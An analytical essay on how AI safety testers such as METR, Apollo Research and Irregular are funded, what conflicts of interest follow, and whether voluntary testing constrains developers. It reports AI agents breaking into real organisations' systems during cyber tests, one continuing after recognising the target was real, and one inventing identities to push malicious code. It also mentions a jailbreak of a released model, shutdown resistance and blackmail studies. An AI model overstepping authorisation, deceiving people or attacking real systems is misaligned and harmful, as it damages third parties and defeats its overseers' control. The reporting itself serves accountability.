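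METR's rules on donations used to be looser. In *FYI*, a fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. The post probably dates from 2025, because a reply to it describes METR's 2024 award from the Audacious Project as coming "last year".

| Kind of support | Barnes's fundraising post | METR's current position |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from frontier developers for evaluations | None accepted to date | Refused |
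| Donations from developers' employees | Allowed, except from senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half of METR's funding | Refused, including gifts made at an employee's direction |
| Free use of developers' models | Accepted | Accepted |

Under the old limit, employees of the assessed companies could together have provided almost half of METR's budget. Many of these employees own shares in their employer, so a damaging report from METR could have reduced the value of the shares that funded their donations. Excluding senior decision-makers kept out the donors who could most easily reward or punish METR, but it did not remove this shared financial interest.

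The current rule deals with this much more thoroughly. It includes gifts made "at the direction of" employees, so it also covers an employee who asks a foundation or a relative to give on their behalf. Enforcement depends partly on donors' honesty, though. METR recommends giving through Every.org, a donation platform that passes gifts on in batches, and it is hard to see how METR could check every small donor's employer.

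### What the rule costs

A tester that turns down fees has to fund all its work from donations, and METR's work is expensive because of the people it needs. Barnes wrote in her fundraising post that developers' arguments for the safety of their models were becoming more complex and increasingly depended on details of how the models were trained. Judging such arguments takes researchers who could work at the frontier companies. METR therefore competes with those companies for staff, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree, especially as the companies' pay was "skyrocketing".

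METR's salaries give some idea of how quickly even a very large grant can run out. An older METR advertisement for a research scientist offered $158,000 to $365,000. Business Standard reported that by September 2026, METR's job postings went as high as $503,000. At that salary, the roughly $17 million that METR got through the Audacious Project would pay about 34 people for one year, with nothing left for computers or rent. Most staff presumably earn less than that.

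METR's *Careers* promises base salaries competitive with the top AI companies. But base salary excludes shares, which a nonprofit cannot give its staff and which can be a large part of what an AI company offers. Companies can also offer researchers a close view of the most advanced systems. Hashim (2026) suggests in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a newsletter piece about outside experts moving into AI companies, that this access may tempt them even more than money.

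METR's finances have improved greatly since Barnes's post. It has secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard. Even before that, Barnes had told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funds but was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a lack of talent, not money. It had around 35 employees at the time, up from 20 in early 2024. Higher pay can help attract talent, but her comments suggest that fees from developers would no longer do much to speed up hiring, at least at METR.

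Not every tester could do the same. The $71 million is about 19 times the combined total of the two Coefficient Giving grants that helped start Apollo Research. METR can show donors a famous chart and years of published work, which a new tester doesn't have. A rule against fees would leave a new tester dependent on a few foundations at the stage when losing one would hurt it most. The rule also means that donors pay to check some of the richest companies in the world, with money they could have spent on something else.

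### What the rule leaves unsolved

In her post, Barnes acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives," citing donations from employees of AI companies and free access to the companies' models as examples. METR has since stopped taking those donations but still accepts the free access.

METR has had free use of developers' models for years as part of its work with them. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement, mentioned computing credits and access to things the public couldn't use. Companies give METR access during evaluations, and Barnes wrote that several also provided it for research outside evaluations. METR doesn't count any of this as compensation, but The Indian Express says that METR gets free credits from companies "in exchange for helping to test their models".

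It is reasonable to treat tokens differently from cash, because they can't pay anyone's salary and a tester can't examine a model without using it. This reasoning applies best to tokens METR uses to evaluate the company that supplied them, and less well to tokens for its general research and engineering, which save METR money it would otherwise have to raise. A developer could also withdraw the tokens. Some readers would reasonably worry about this, which is what matters under the argument from public trust. METR could remove part of the worry by paying the public price for its research use, though it would then need to raise even more from donors.

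In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access close to that of its own risk-assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The arrangement is consistent with a ban on funding, but it makes METR's work depend more on what a developer is willing to provide, which could itself cause bias.

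METR's contract with the European AI Office raises a different concern. A regulator doesn't profit from a lenient assessment as a developer might, so the contract gives readers little reason to distrust a clean report. But a sceptic could say that METR has some reason to emphasise the risk of losing control of AI, because it gains work and influence if regulators take that risk seriously. The contract is small, which weakens this objection.

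METR says a wide range of independent donors helps keep its evaluations trustworthy. That range protects it from any single donor's threat to leave, but protects it less well if many of its donors share an outlook. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* notes that several funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. If a developer's fee makes readers doubt favorable findings, money from people who worry about AI might make them doubt unfavorable ones. METR's other donors weaken this objection, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing the size of each gift.

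This kind of doubt has already had political consequences. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to have permanent access to AI companies and named METR as a suitable one. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026), David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, then disputed METR's independence, citing its ties to staff and investors connected with Anthropic. Other critics accused METR and Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hurt competitors and open-source projects. Infobae found no evidence that METR takes instructions from Anthropic.

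Refusing Anthropic's money didn't protect METR from suspicion, but it meant Sacks had to rely on personal and professional connections, which are weaker grounds for suspicion than a payment would have been. Those connections are real, though. METR's staff includes Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic, and Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind. Barnes said METR needed that kind of experience to judge developers' arguments. If METR hired only people with no connection to the companies, it would look more independent but probably do worse work.

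People can also move from testers to AI companies. Hashim compares the flow of experts into these companies with the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police, where the prospect of a job can change someone's incentives too subtly for anyone to notice. A tester's employees may hope to work for a developer one day, and the salaries developers pay strengthen that hope. A ban on taking company money can't remove it.

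Taking no fee also doesn't leave METR free to say whatever it likes. METR sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality. Staff may comment on developers only from public information, and METR's policy asks them to avoid sweeping comparisons between companies except in official communications. These rules sensibly protect secrets that developers have shared, and developers would probably share fewer without them. But when staff say nothing about a company, outsiders can't tell whether they have nothing to report or aren't allowed to speak.

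## The case for selling safety testing as a service

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view of fees from METR. It asks its clients to pay, and since January 2026 it has also had investors to satisfy. It still tests some of the most closely watched models. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

Arguments for charging fees don't by themselves justify taking investment, because a tester can do the first without the second. Apollo Research charged clients while it was still a nonprofit, and the nonprofits Epoch AI and FAR.AI also do paid work.

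### Why a tester might charge

Developers make money from their models, so testing those models is arguably a cost of doing business. If a foundation pays for the tests, it subsidizes a rich company and has less money left for work that nobody will buy. Apollo Research says that evaluators should be "fairly compensated" and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It asks clients to pay until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising", and it doesn't claim that fees are the best possible arrangement.

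Donations can also be too slow for a growing organisation. Apollo Research (2024) reported after its first year that it had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts. Even so, it had lost some people to industry because it couldn't make offers quickly or pay the salaries they wanted.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, expects testers to need much more money as they automate their work. In *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay, he estimates that automated safety work could use $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027. The lower figure is nearly three times the combined value of Coefficient Giving's two grants to Apollo Research. Hobbhahn thinks philanthropists should fund some of this work, but he guesses that venture capital moves faster on average. Donors can sometimes move quickly too, at least for a well-known tester, as when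 METR secured $71 million in commitments over six months.

Commercial testers can also argue that a client who pays for a test wants the answer and will act on it, whereas a report nobody ordered is easy to ignore. Hobbhahn thinks, more broadly, that for some kinds of safety work researchers now learn at least as much from customers as from traditional research. For example, a business whose coding agent has deleted a database will soon notice whether a monitoring tool prevents another deletion.

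This is plausible for monitoring tools, but there is little public evidence that fees make frontier developers listen to safety assessments. OpenAI changed its procedure for gpt-oss after outside criticism, but it doesn't name the assessors it pays. Google strengthened its manipulation tests after FAR.AI's disclosure, and Founders Pledge's account of the case mentions no fee from Google. Developers evidently act on some findings they didn't pay for. A fee might matter more when the fix is expensive or would delay a release, but a developer in that position also has the most reason to look for a more agreeable tester.

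### What serious testing costs

Safety testing is getting more expensive, whoever pays for it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that larger tests were using so much computing power that good security benchmarks were becoming prohibitively expensive to build.

Axios reported that EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the open market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The AI Safety Fund's average grant, roughly half a million dollars, would cover five to ten flaws if none of it went to staff or computing.

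Most evaluations don't need anything this unusual, so the price isn't typical. But costs like this are a reason a small nonprofit might want a client with a large budget. A rich client won't necessarily want to spend the money, though. Canal said that one frontier company dismissed his concern and suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws.

A tester can spend its fees on computers and staff, but it also needs time with a model before release, which only the developer can give. Some testers told Axios that this time had shrunk from weeks to days.

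### How Apollo Research became a company

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, a charity that had housed it as a project, and becoming a *public benefit corporation* (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. Apollo Research said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. It gave no sales figures, so outsiders can't check whether demand has grown faster than donations.

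Hobbhahn argues in his essay that, in the longer term, if AI agents do much of the world's work, their owners will need tools to keep them under control. He thinks this market could be huge, and estimates that IT security is worth about 5–10% of the IT market. He also observes that the most influential organisations in almost every field have been private companies and governments, rarely nonprofits. He hopes people who care about catastrophic risks will own some of the leading safety companies, because a company that responds only to existing demand would act too late.

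The venture firm 50Y led a seed round, usually a startup's first substantial investment. Apollo Research named the other investors, including the Safe AI Fund, founded by Geoff Ralston, but didn't disclose the amount. Ralston says in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety and security "don't need to be at odds with profit and progress", though he accepts that some problems call for public investment and sustained research. He invests in companies like this one for a living, so his optimism isn't independent evidence that the business model works.

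The investment is mainly for products. Apollo Research sells Watcher, a tool for organisations that use AI agents to write software. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher's two parts. One monitors agents as they work and can block or redirect them, and the other helps customers study what their agents have done. The company says on its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, that Watcher monitors "trillions of agent tokens a month" for fast-growing companies that build agents and for multinational enterprises. This is the company's own figure, and a token count is weak evidence of revenue.

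Apollo Research's new company hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property that donors had funded at the nonprofit, and bought what it wanted at that price. Without a step like this, investors could have acquired the results of charitable grants for nothing. Apollo Research didn't publish the price or the valuer's name, and such research must be hard to value because few comparable sales exist. It said it had been open with foundations since 2023 about a possible change of legal form. In January it hadn't decided the nonprofit's future, but it intended to spend the remaining funds in line with the nonprofit's mission.

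Philanthropy still pays for part of the governance work and some of the research. Hobbhahn, the main advocate of the commercial model, doesn't expect it to fund the whole field. He thinks most governance work and most theoretical research are too hard to turn into products and should stay in nonprofits or in small teams free from profit pressure.

### What other sellers do

Irregular sells more directly to frontier developers than Watcher does. Its *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* says that the company spends much of its time designing and building evaluations for governments and AI organisations. Irregular also has a platform for running cybersecurity evaluations, which it says is helping "multiple top frontier labs" to measure risk. The company is venture-backed and announced $80 million in funding in 2025. A company in this business has only a few large potential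 customers, and they are also the companies whose models it tests.

Watcher could make Apollo Research less dependent on frontier developers. If thousands of ordinary businesses bought it, Apollo Research could afford to lose OpenAI as a testing client, much as METR can because of its donors. This may be the best argument for adding a product, but it holds only if most sales are to companies that Apollo Research doesn't assess.

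EquiStamp builds tests to order. Hobbhahn places another company, Gray Swan, somewhere between red teaming and computer security. FAR.AI shows that a tester can sell its services without having shareholders, although it needed a donor to supplement its European contract. Investors might also have provided that money, but they would have wanted a return.

### Two reasons to please a developer

A tester that depends on fees already has a reason to keep a developer happy, and selling the developer a monitoring tool gives it another. If, hypothetically, a developer paid $200,000 for an evaluation and $2 million a year for monitoring software, a harsh report would put at risk ten times the evaluation fee, and the subscription would come up for renewal every year.

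There is no public evidence that any developer Apollo Research assesses also buys Watcher. But Apollo Research said in January that the product would go first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which could easily include frontier developers. Its published conflict-of-interest rules don't clearly cover such sales. They ban grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, outside its contracts with them, but a software subscription is neither. The rules date from November 2025, two months before the company announced its plans for a product. A rule against selling Watcher to any developer it assesses would close this gap, but Apollo Research would lose some obvious customers.

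OpenAI's goodwill is valuable to Apollo Research even if OpenAI never buys its product, Watcher. The home page that advertises Watcher quotes praise from Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. They praise Apollo Research's work on scheming, not its software, but few endorsements could do more to impress a business looking for protection against misbehaving agents. Apollo Research would presumably lose these endorsements if its relationship with OpenAI went bad.

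The product also creates the opposite incentive, because a company that sells protection against badly behaved agents benefits when people worry about them. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, a job advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a successful attempt to red-team Anthropic's auto-mode, a feature that lets a coding agent keep working without a person approving every step. Apollo Research has since tested a comparable feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If Apollo Research finds that the developers' built-in controls are weak, businesses have more reason to buy Watcher.

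Nothing suggests that Apollo Research has softened or exaggerated a finding. But we can't assume that its incentives to do each cancel out. Readers may suspect that a tester wrote a mild report to protect a client or an alarming one to sell software. A tester that charges only for evaluations avoids the second suspicion.

Separating the staff could help, and Apollo Research said in January that it was building a separate product arm. In practice, the separation looks looser. By May, Apollo had a single monitoring team with two subteams, research and product, that "feed into each other", and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn under "Monitoring & Product". The overlap is useful because researchers learn from seeing how their monitors perform for customers. But Hobbhahn, who has final responsibility for the evaluations, also has to make the product succeed.

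### Drifting away from safety

Hobbhahn also warns of a danger he calls "getting pulled sideways". In his example, an organisation sells safety evaluations to developers, but the developers will pay more for capability tests and for training environments that make their models more capable. Each sale might seem justified because the profits could fund safety work. He says that he personally worries about this kind of motivated reasoning, and that safety products are "an actively bad idea" if commercial and safety incentives don't match closely enough.

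Supporters of safety startups reply that few have gone wrong in this way. *AI safety needs startups*, a LessWrong post, treats Anthropic as the strongest example of drift, because it began as a safety company and now advances AI capabilities. The post also credits Anthropic with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and says there are too few other cases to call drift a structural flaw. That's fair, but most of these startups are young. If Hobbhahn is right about motivated reasoning, drift will also be hard to spot, because each step will have a plausible explanation.

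Apollo Research no longer puts evaluations first. In May 2026 it called them its second priority, behind research into whether and how scheming will arise in future models. It gave a scientific reason, that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. The new first priority also looks harder to sell than evaluations, so the change isn't a sign of commercial drift.

### What mission directors can prevent

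Apollo Research has reserved two board seats for *mission directors*, who must be independent of the company and its funders. An ordinary director of a public benefit corporation weighs the mission against profit, but a mission director has a special mandate to put the mission first. The reserved seats are the third and the sixth. The board had only three members in January, so it started with one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the course of AI. He had been an official adviser to Apollo Research since April 2024, so he knew the organisation well but wasn't a complete outsider.

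A mission director can ask awkward questions and vote against a profitable but harmful contract. If the board goes ahead anyway, the director can resign publicly, which would embarrass a company whose business depends on trust. But mission directors with only a third of the votes, whether one of three or two of six, lose whenever the other directors agree. In its January announcement, Apollo Research didn't mention a veto or explain who can appoint and remove mission directors, but it said it was working on further safeguards.

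Luthien, another AI safety company that is becoming a public benefit corporation, has written a stronger appointment rule. A separate body will elect its mission director, just as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors. But Luthien has put off the appointment and set no deadline. Its founders also hold shares with seven times the usual votes, which protects the mission only as long as they want to protect it.

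In a law review article about startups with structures of this kind, Weiss (2026) doubts that the structures do much to protect the public. Outsiders whom a company appoints to defend its mission often lack the expertise or leverage to stand up to its founders and investors. Kokotajlo plainly has the expertise, so his leverage is the greater worry.

Mission seats also guard against some problems better than others. A board would probably discuss a plan to start selling training environments, so a mission director could oppose it. The board is much less likely to notice that an evaluator has described a worrying result slightly more gently because the client was sensitive about it. Preventing that would take rules for the evaluators, or an outsider who can read their drafts and raw results.

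### When someone buys the tester

Investors in a startup usually expect to get their money back by selling their shares, and the buyer may be a company with its own interest in AI. This has happened to several firms that test AI systems. Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, which mainly supplied training data but also evaluated models. In 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for red teaming.

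The consequences depend on who buys the tester. Cisco sells security products to businesses, so Robust Intelligence still has reasons to find faults in other companies' models, even if it gains an interest in selling Cisco's products. A tester owned by OpenAI can't assess OpenAI from the outside, and rival developers would have good reason not to show it their unreleased models. Its tools may become more useful because OpenAI's engineers can use them every day, but the public loses a possible independent tester.

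Apollo Research's ban on investments from organisations it evaluates should stop a developer from quietly buying a small stake. It might not stop a sale of the whole company, and a board can change its own policy. A mission director's objection would matter most in a takeover, when the other directors might also have the most money at stake. A charter that required the mission directors' consent to any sale to a developer would be much stronger protection than a seat on the board.

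### The 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, customers learned that a commercial tester can itself cause harm. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations from, or while interacting with, a test environment belonging to the commercial tester Irregular. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

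Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when they were connected to the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the problem until Anthropic's review in late July.

Anthropic attributed the error to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It said that both companies could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That explanation is convenient for a company that sells the models, and it is only partly reassuring because, by Anthropic's own account, one of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

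OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise, and OpenAI said a misconfiguration in the test environment had allowed the internet connection.

Meta followed a day later and assigned blame most bluntly. Its spokesperson said "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given one of Meta's models access to the internet (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Meta said it learned of the breach from Irregular.

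Irregular didn't dispute this in the statements news organisations reported. It told Reuters that this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. It also said no issues remained open and promised a white paper on running such tests safely. Irregular may have agreed with Meta, but a tester whose main customers include these developers is badly placed to argue with one of them in public, even if it thinks the customer shares the blame.

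The incidents also show the risk of relying on a few specialists. Three competing developers used the same supplier, so one fault in its environment affected all of them. Anthropic now plans to check its testing suppliers more rigorously, and said it was talking to METR, which refuses developers' fees, about an independent review of the incidents. METR may therefore examine the work of a supplier that depends on those fees.

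Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute had its own incident in the same weeks, so the profit motive may not be to blame. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Shivam (2026) reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that an agent took unauthorised action against real targets in ten of those runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

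Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* reported that the institute, unlike Irregular, had given the agents internet access on purpose, in line with its standard procedures. The institute said it had found no real-world harm. Anthropic thanked the institute for its leadership and said the case called for a broader discussion of how to test such agents safely. But Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's dangers, blamed Anthropic, saying it had less control over its models than it thought.

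The public body did find its problem sooner. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and published an account a week later. The fault in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for about three months. Two cases can't show that public testers are generally more careful, especially since the institute knew its agents were online and had more reason to watch their traffic. The institute could also publish its own account, whereas details of Irregular's incidents came mainly from Irregular's clients. A tester working under confidentiality agreements like OpenAI's might need a client's permission to describe its own mistakes.

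## The case that voluntary testing mainly serves the companies

Some critics think voluntary testing mostly helps the developers, who look supervised while still making every decision themselves. METR and Apollo Research disagree about fees, but both believe outside testing makes AI safer. Refusing fees doesn't answer the critics' objection, because a developer can ignore an unpaid tester's report as easily as one it paid for, and it gets the unpaid work for free.

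The fullest version of the argument comes from an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The adviser suggests that people who fund or work on evaluations should support ControlAI instead, so the adviser has a stake in the argument. Outsiders can check part of it, such as whether a test has ever delayed a release. The claim that testing has held back binding laws is much harder to settle, because it is a judgement about political strategy.

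### Testers can't stop a release

A test makes people safer only if someone acts on a bad result. When Apollo Research published its account of how evaluations would reduce risk, it assumed that regulations would require outside audits, and action when an audit found something worrying. The critics say those regulations don't exist, so a developer can read an alarming report and release the model anyway.

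Defenders of testing reply that the EU, South Korea and several American states now have AI laws, and that evaluators' work helped bring about such laws, but they don't name a law that passed because of an evaluation. A law can also require a developer to arrange a test without letting anyone block the release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei himself wants legislation to make testing mandatory and to let regulators block both commercial releases and internal use of a model. His request implies that American regulators lack a general power to do this.

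Developers' promises once looked like a substitute for regulation. A developer would promise in advance to add certain safeguards, or to pause, if testers found that its model had a dangerous ability. Anthropic made promises like this in its responsible scaling policy, but later dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, one supporter of the original policy said that the plan had always depended on such promises becoming regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely.

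Critics used to have a more basic complaint, that outsiders hardly tested unreleased models at all. In the first half of 2023, METR examined GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release, but a year later it seemed to have had no special access since. Google DeepMind had given the British institute minimal early access, and had paid other outside groups to spend several weeks testing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was hard to put into practice. Someone who had worked on METR's tests of Anthropic's models remembered mundane obstacles, such as changing computer systems and changing contacts on both sides, but thought sharing a model was otherwise easy.

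Pre-release testing has become much more common since then. The British institute had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025. Anthropic already works with three evaluators and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for assessments inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of testers but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

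Better access hasn't given the testers authority. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Apollo Research, itself a tester, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these assessments "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

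### Whether outside findings have changed releases

The adviser to ControlAI wrote that, as far as they knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything, and that nobody had blocked, postponed or constrained a model before its deployment. The public record does include at least one model that was withdrawn from the market after release because of an outside finding.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the Amazon report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in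 real time.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also disputes how serious the finding was, because in its own tests less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the exploit code.

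The Amazon researchers don't appear to have been contracted testers, and their finding had its effect because a government used a legal power. That supports the critics' view that testers lack authority. But the government acted on someone else's technical report, so the case also suggests that a regulator with authority would need people who can find such faults. Afterwards, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to certain models and their safeguards so they could test both before a broad release.

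Other recent delays came from inside the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to internal testing, and Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute published results showing that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks far more often than two earlier models. Vanguard doesn't mention any restriction on GPT-6 Astra in response. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute's results also influenced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

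Anthropic announced two separate delays that November, which some coverage treated as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. Anthropic had also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the training delay as a proactive step. Neither account attributes either delay to an outside finding.

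Even the existence of a delay can be hard to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. It does find one piece of supporting evidence in Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and where a false statement would carry legal risk.

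Smaller changes are easier to document. Developers fixed problems that the British and American institutes found before launch, and OpenAI revised its gpt-oss experiment after outside criticism. The critics can accept these examples and still say that a developer will make an easy fix but won't give up a valuable release. We can't measure how often that happens, because testers deliver most findings privately. Developers could make this measurable by publishing each outside recommendation and their response, including any effect on the release date.

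### Reassuring the public

Critics also claim that a tester's name in a system card makes the public feel safer than it should. People sometimes call this *safety-washing*, by analogy with *greenwashing*, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record.

Anthropic used outside testing as reassurance when it brought back Fable 5, less than three weeks after an outside finding had led to the model's suspension. It wrote that researchers from the American institute CAISI had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The statement may be accurate, but the announcement doesn't describe CAISI's tests or what they left out. Readers had to take the company's word for what its assessors thought.

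Readers may also have thought older system cards covered more than they did. Apollo Research now says that tests of a model's final version, the usual kind until recently, could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. However, the critics don't show how many people read system cards or trust a model more because of them.

A related worry is that accurate results can mislead people who know little about AI. If a tester tells a minister that a model can't yet help cause a catastrophe, the minister may relax when there is little time left to prepare. One sympathiser concludes that testers should selectively share information that makes people take the danger more seriously. That would probably ruin a tester like METR, whose warnings are useful because it also reports when a model isn't dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion, METR's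 founder, Barnes, describes its approach as "boring and neutral and straightforward", with the aim of explaining rather than persuading.

The critics also think testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. They believe developers should have to prove that their research won't cause human extinction, and that testing instead lets them carry on until somebody else proves a particular model is dangerous. The British institute says its tests aren't meant to designate any system as safe.

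Defenders answer that the public usually has to persuade legislators before any new industry faces such a duty. American drug makers didn't have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, after decades of weaker laws and a public outcry over a disaster. Defenders hope voluntary testing can similarly prepare for a strict rule on AI companies. The comparison also partly supports the critics, since it took a disaster to get the strict drug rule passed.

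Gyges makes the harshest version of this charge, arguing that offering METR as a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. Amodei later called for regulators who can block releases, which is hard to reconcile with that motive. But his call puts no burden on Anthropic unless Congress acts on it, and until then Anthropic can point to METR as a check.

### Keeping quiet about extinction

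The critics say that testers avoid talking about human extinction so that developers will keep working with them, and that the public takes this silence to mean nothing is urgent. The ControlAI adviser searched three testers' websites for the word "extinction" and found no results on the British institute's site, two on METR's and one on Apollo Research's.

A word count is a crude measure, because testers often write about "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control" and mean something similar. Their leaders have also given blunt public warnings. In the podcast interview *The most important graph in AI right now*, Barnes says she wouldn't be surprised if AI models could improve themselves autonomously within as little as two years. She also says she wants to dispel the idea that "the experts must be on top of this", which is nearly the opposite of the reassurance critics accuse testers of giving.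 Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, has testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI.

The critics have better evidence for their claim that testers and developers are socially close. As Gyges notes, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes evaluation organisations as being in "an odd web of incentives and associations". Such ties could lead a tester to choose milder words even if it took no fees. They don't show that METR has done so, and a tester also has reason to avoid dramatic language if it wants to be credible to sceptical officials.

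The campaign group ControlAI finds experts' warnings about extinction more useful than test results, but it still cites an experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research on models that resist being shut down, and Anthropic's own research on models that resort to blackmail. So the critics object mainly to testing by developers' partners, and much less to testing itself.

### Staff, money and binding rules

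The last part of the argument is about what testers' staff and donors would otherwise have done. One participant in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion guessed that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into plans that combined evaluations with conditional promises by companies. Another thought this was too high, because many people had kept studying how to prevent or understand misaligned AI. The guess also covers work on companies' promises, so it isn't an estimate of the share that went to testers alone.

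Barnes replied that only two or three of METR's staff had been in full-time technical safety jobs before they joined. Another participant objected that about half the names on METR's staff list had been around the field for years, and listed 14, including Barnes. Barnes went through the names one by one, saying that one person had joined straight from an undergraduate degree, another had joined partway through a doctorate, and several had done policy work, grantmaking or other jobs that weren't technical research. She accepted that she had overstated her point at first, but still thought METR hadn't greatly reduced the supply of technical safety researchers. By comparison, she named 30 people at Anthropic who had already worked on technical safety.

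Barnes's critics agreed that METR had absorbed fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI. They also said technical researchers weren't the scarcest kind of staff, and they cared more about generalists, entrepreneurs and good communicators. A campaign for legislation would need those people, so Barnes's count of technical researchers doesn't settle the dispute. Neither side could show how many of METR's staff would otherwise have worked on legislation. It's also uncertain whether donors would otherwise have funded advocacy or other research.

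Even with more staff and money, campaigners might not have won stricter laws. The Anthropic employee who wrote the LessWrong post said there had been almost no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs, and saw this as a bigger setback for people who wanted an immediate pause than for supporters of conditional promises. The participant who had offered the 60% guess replied that political support for slowing AI was about what they had expected in 2023, or slightly better.

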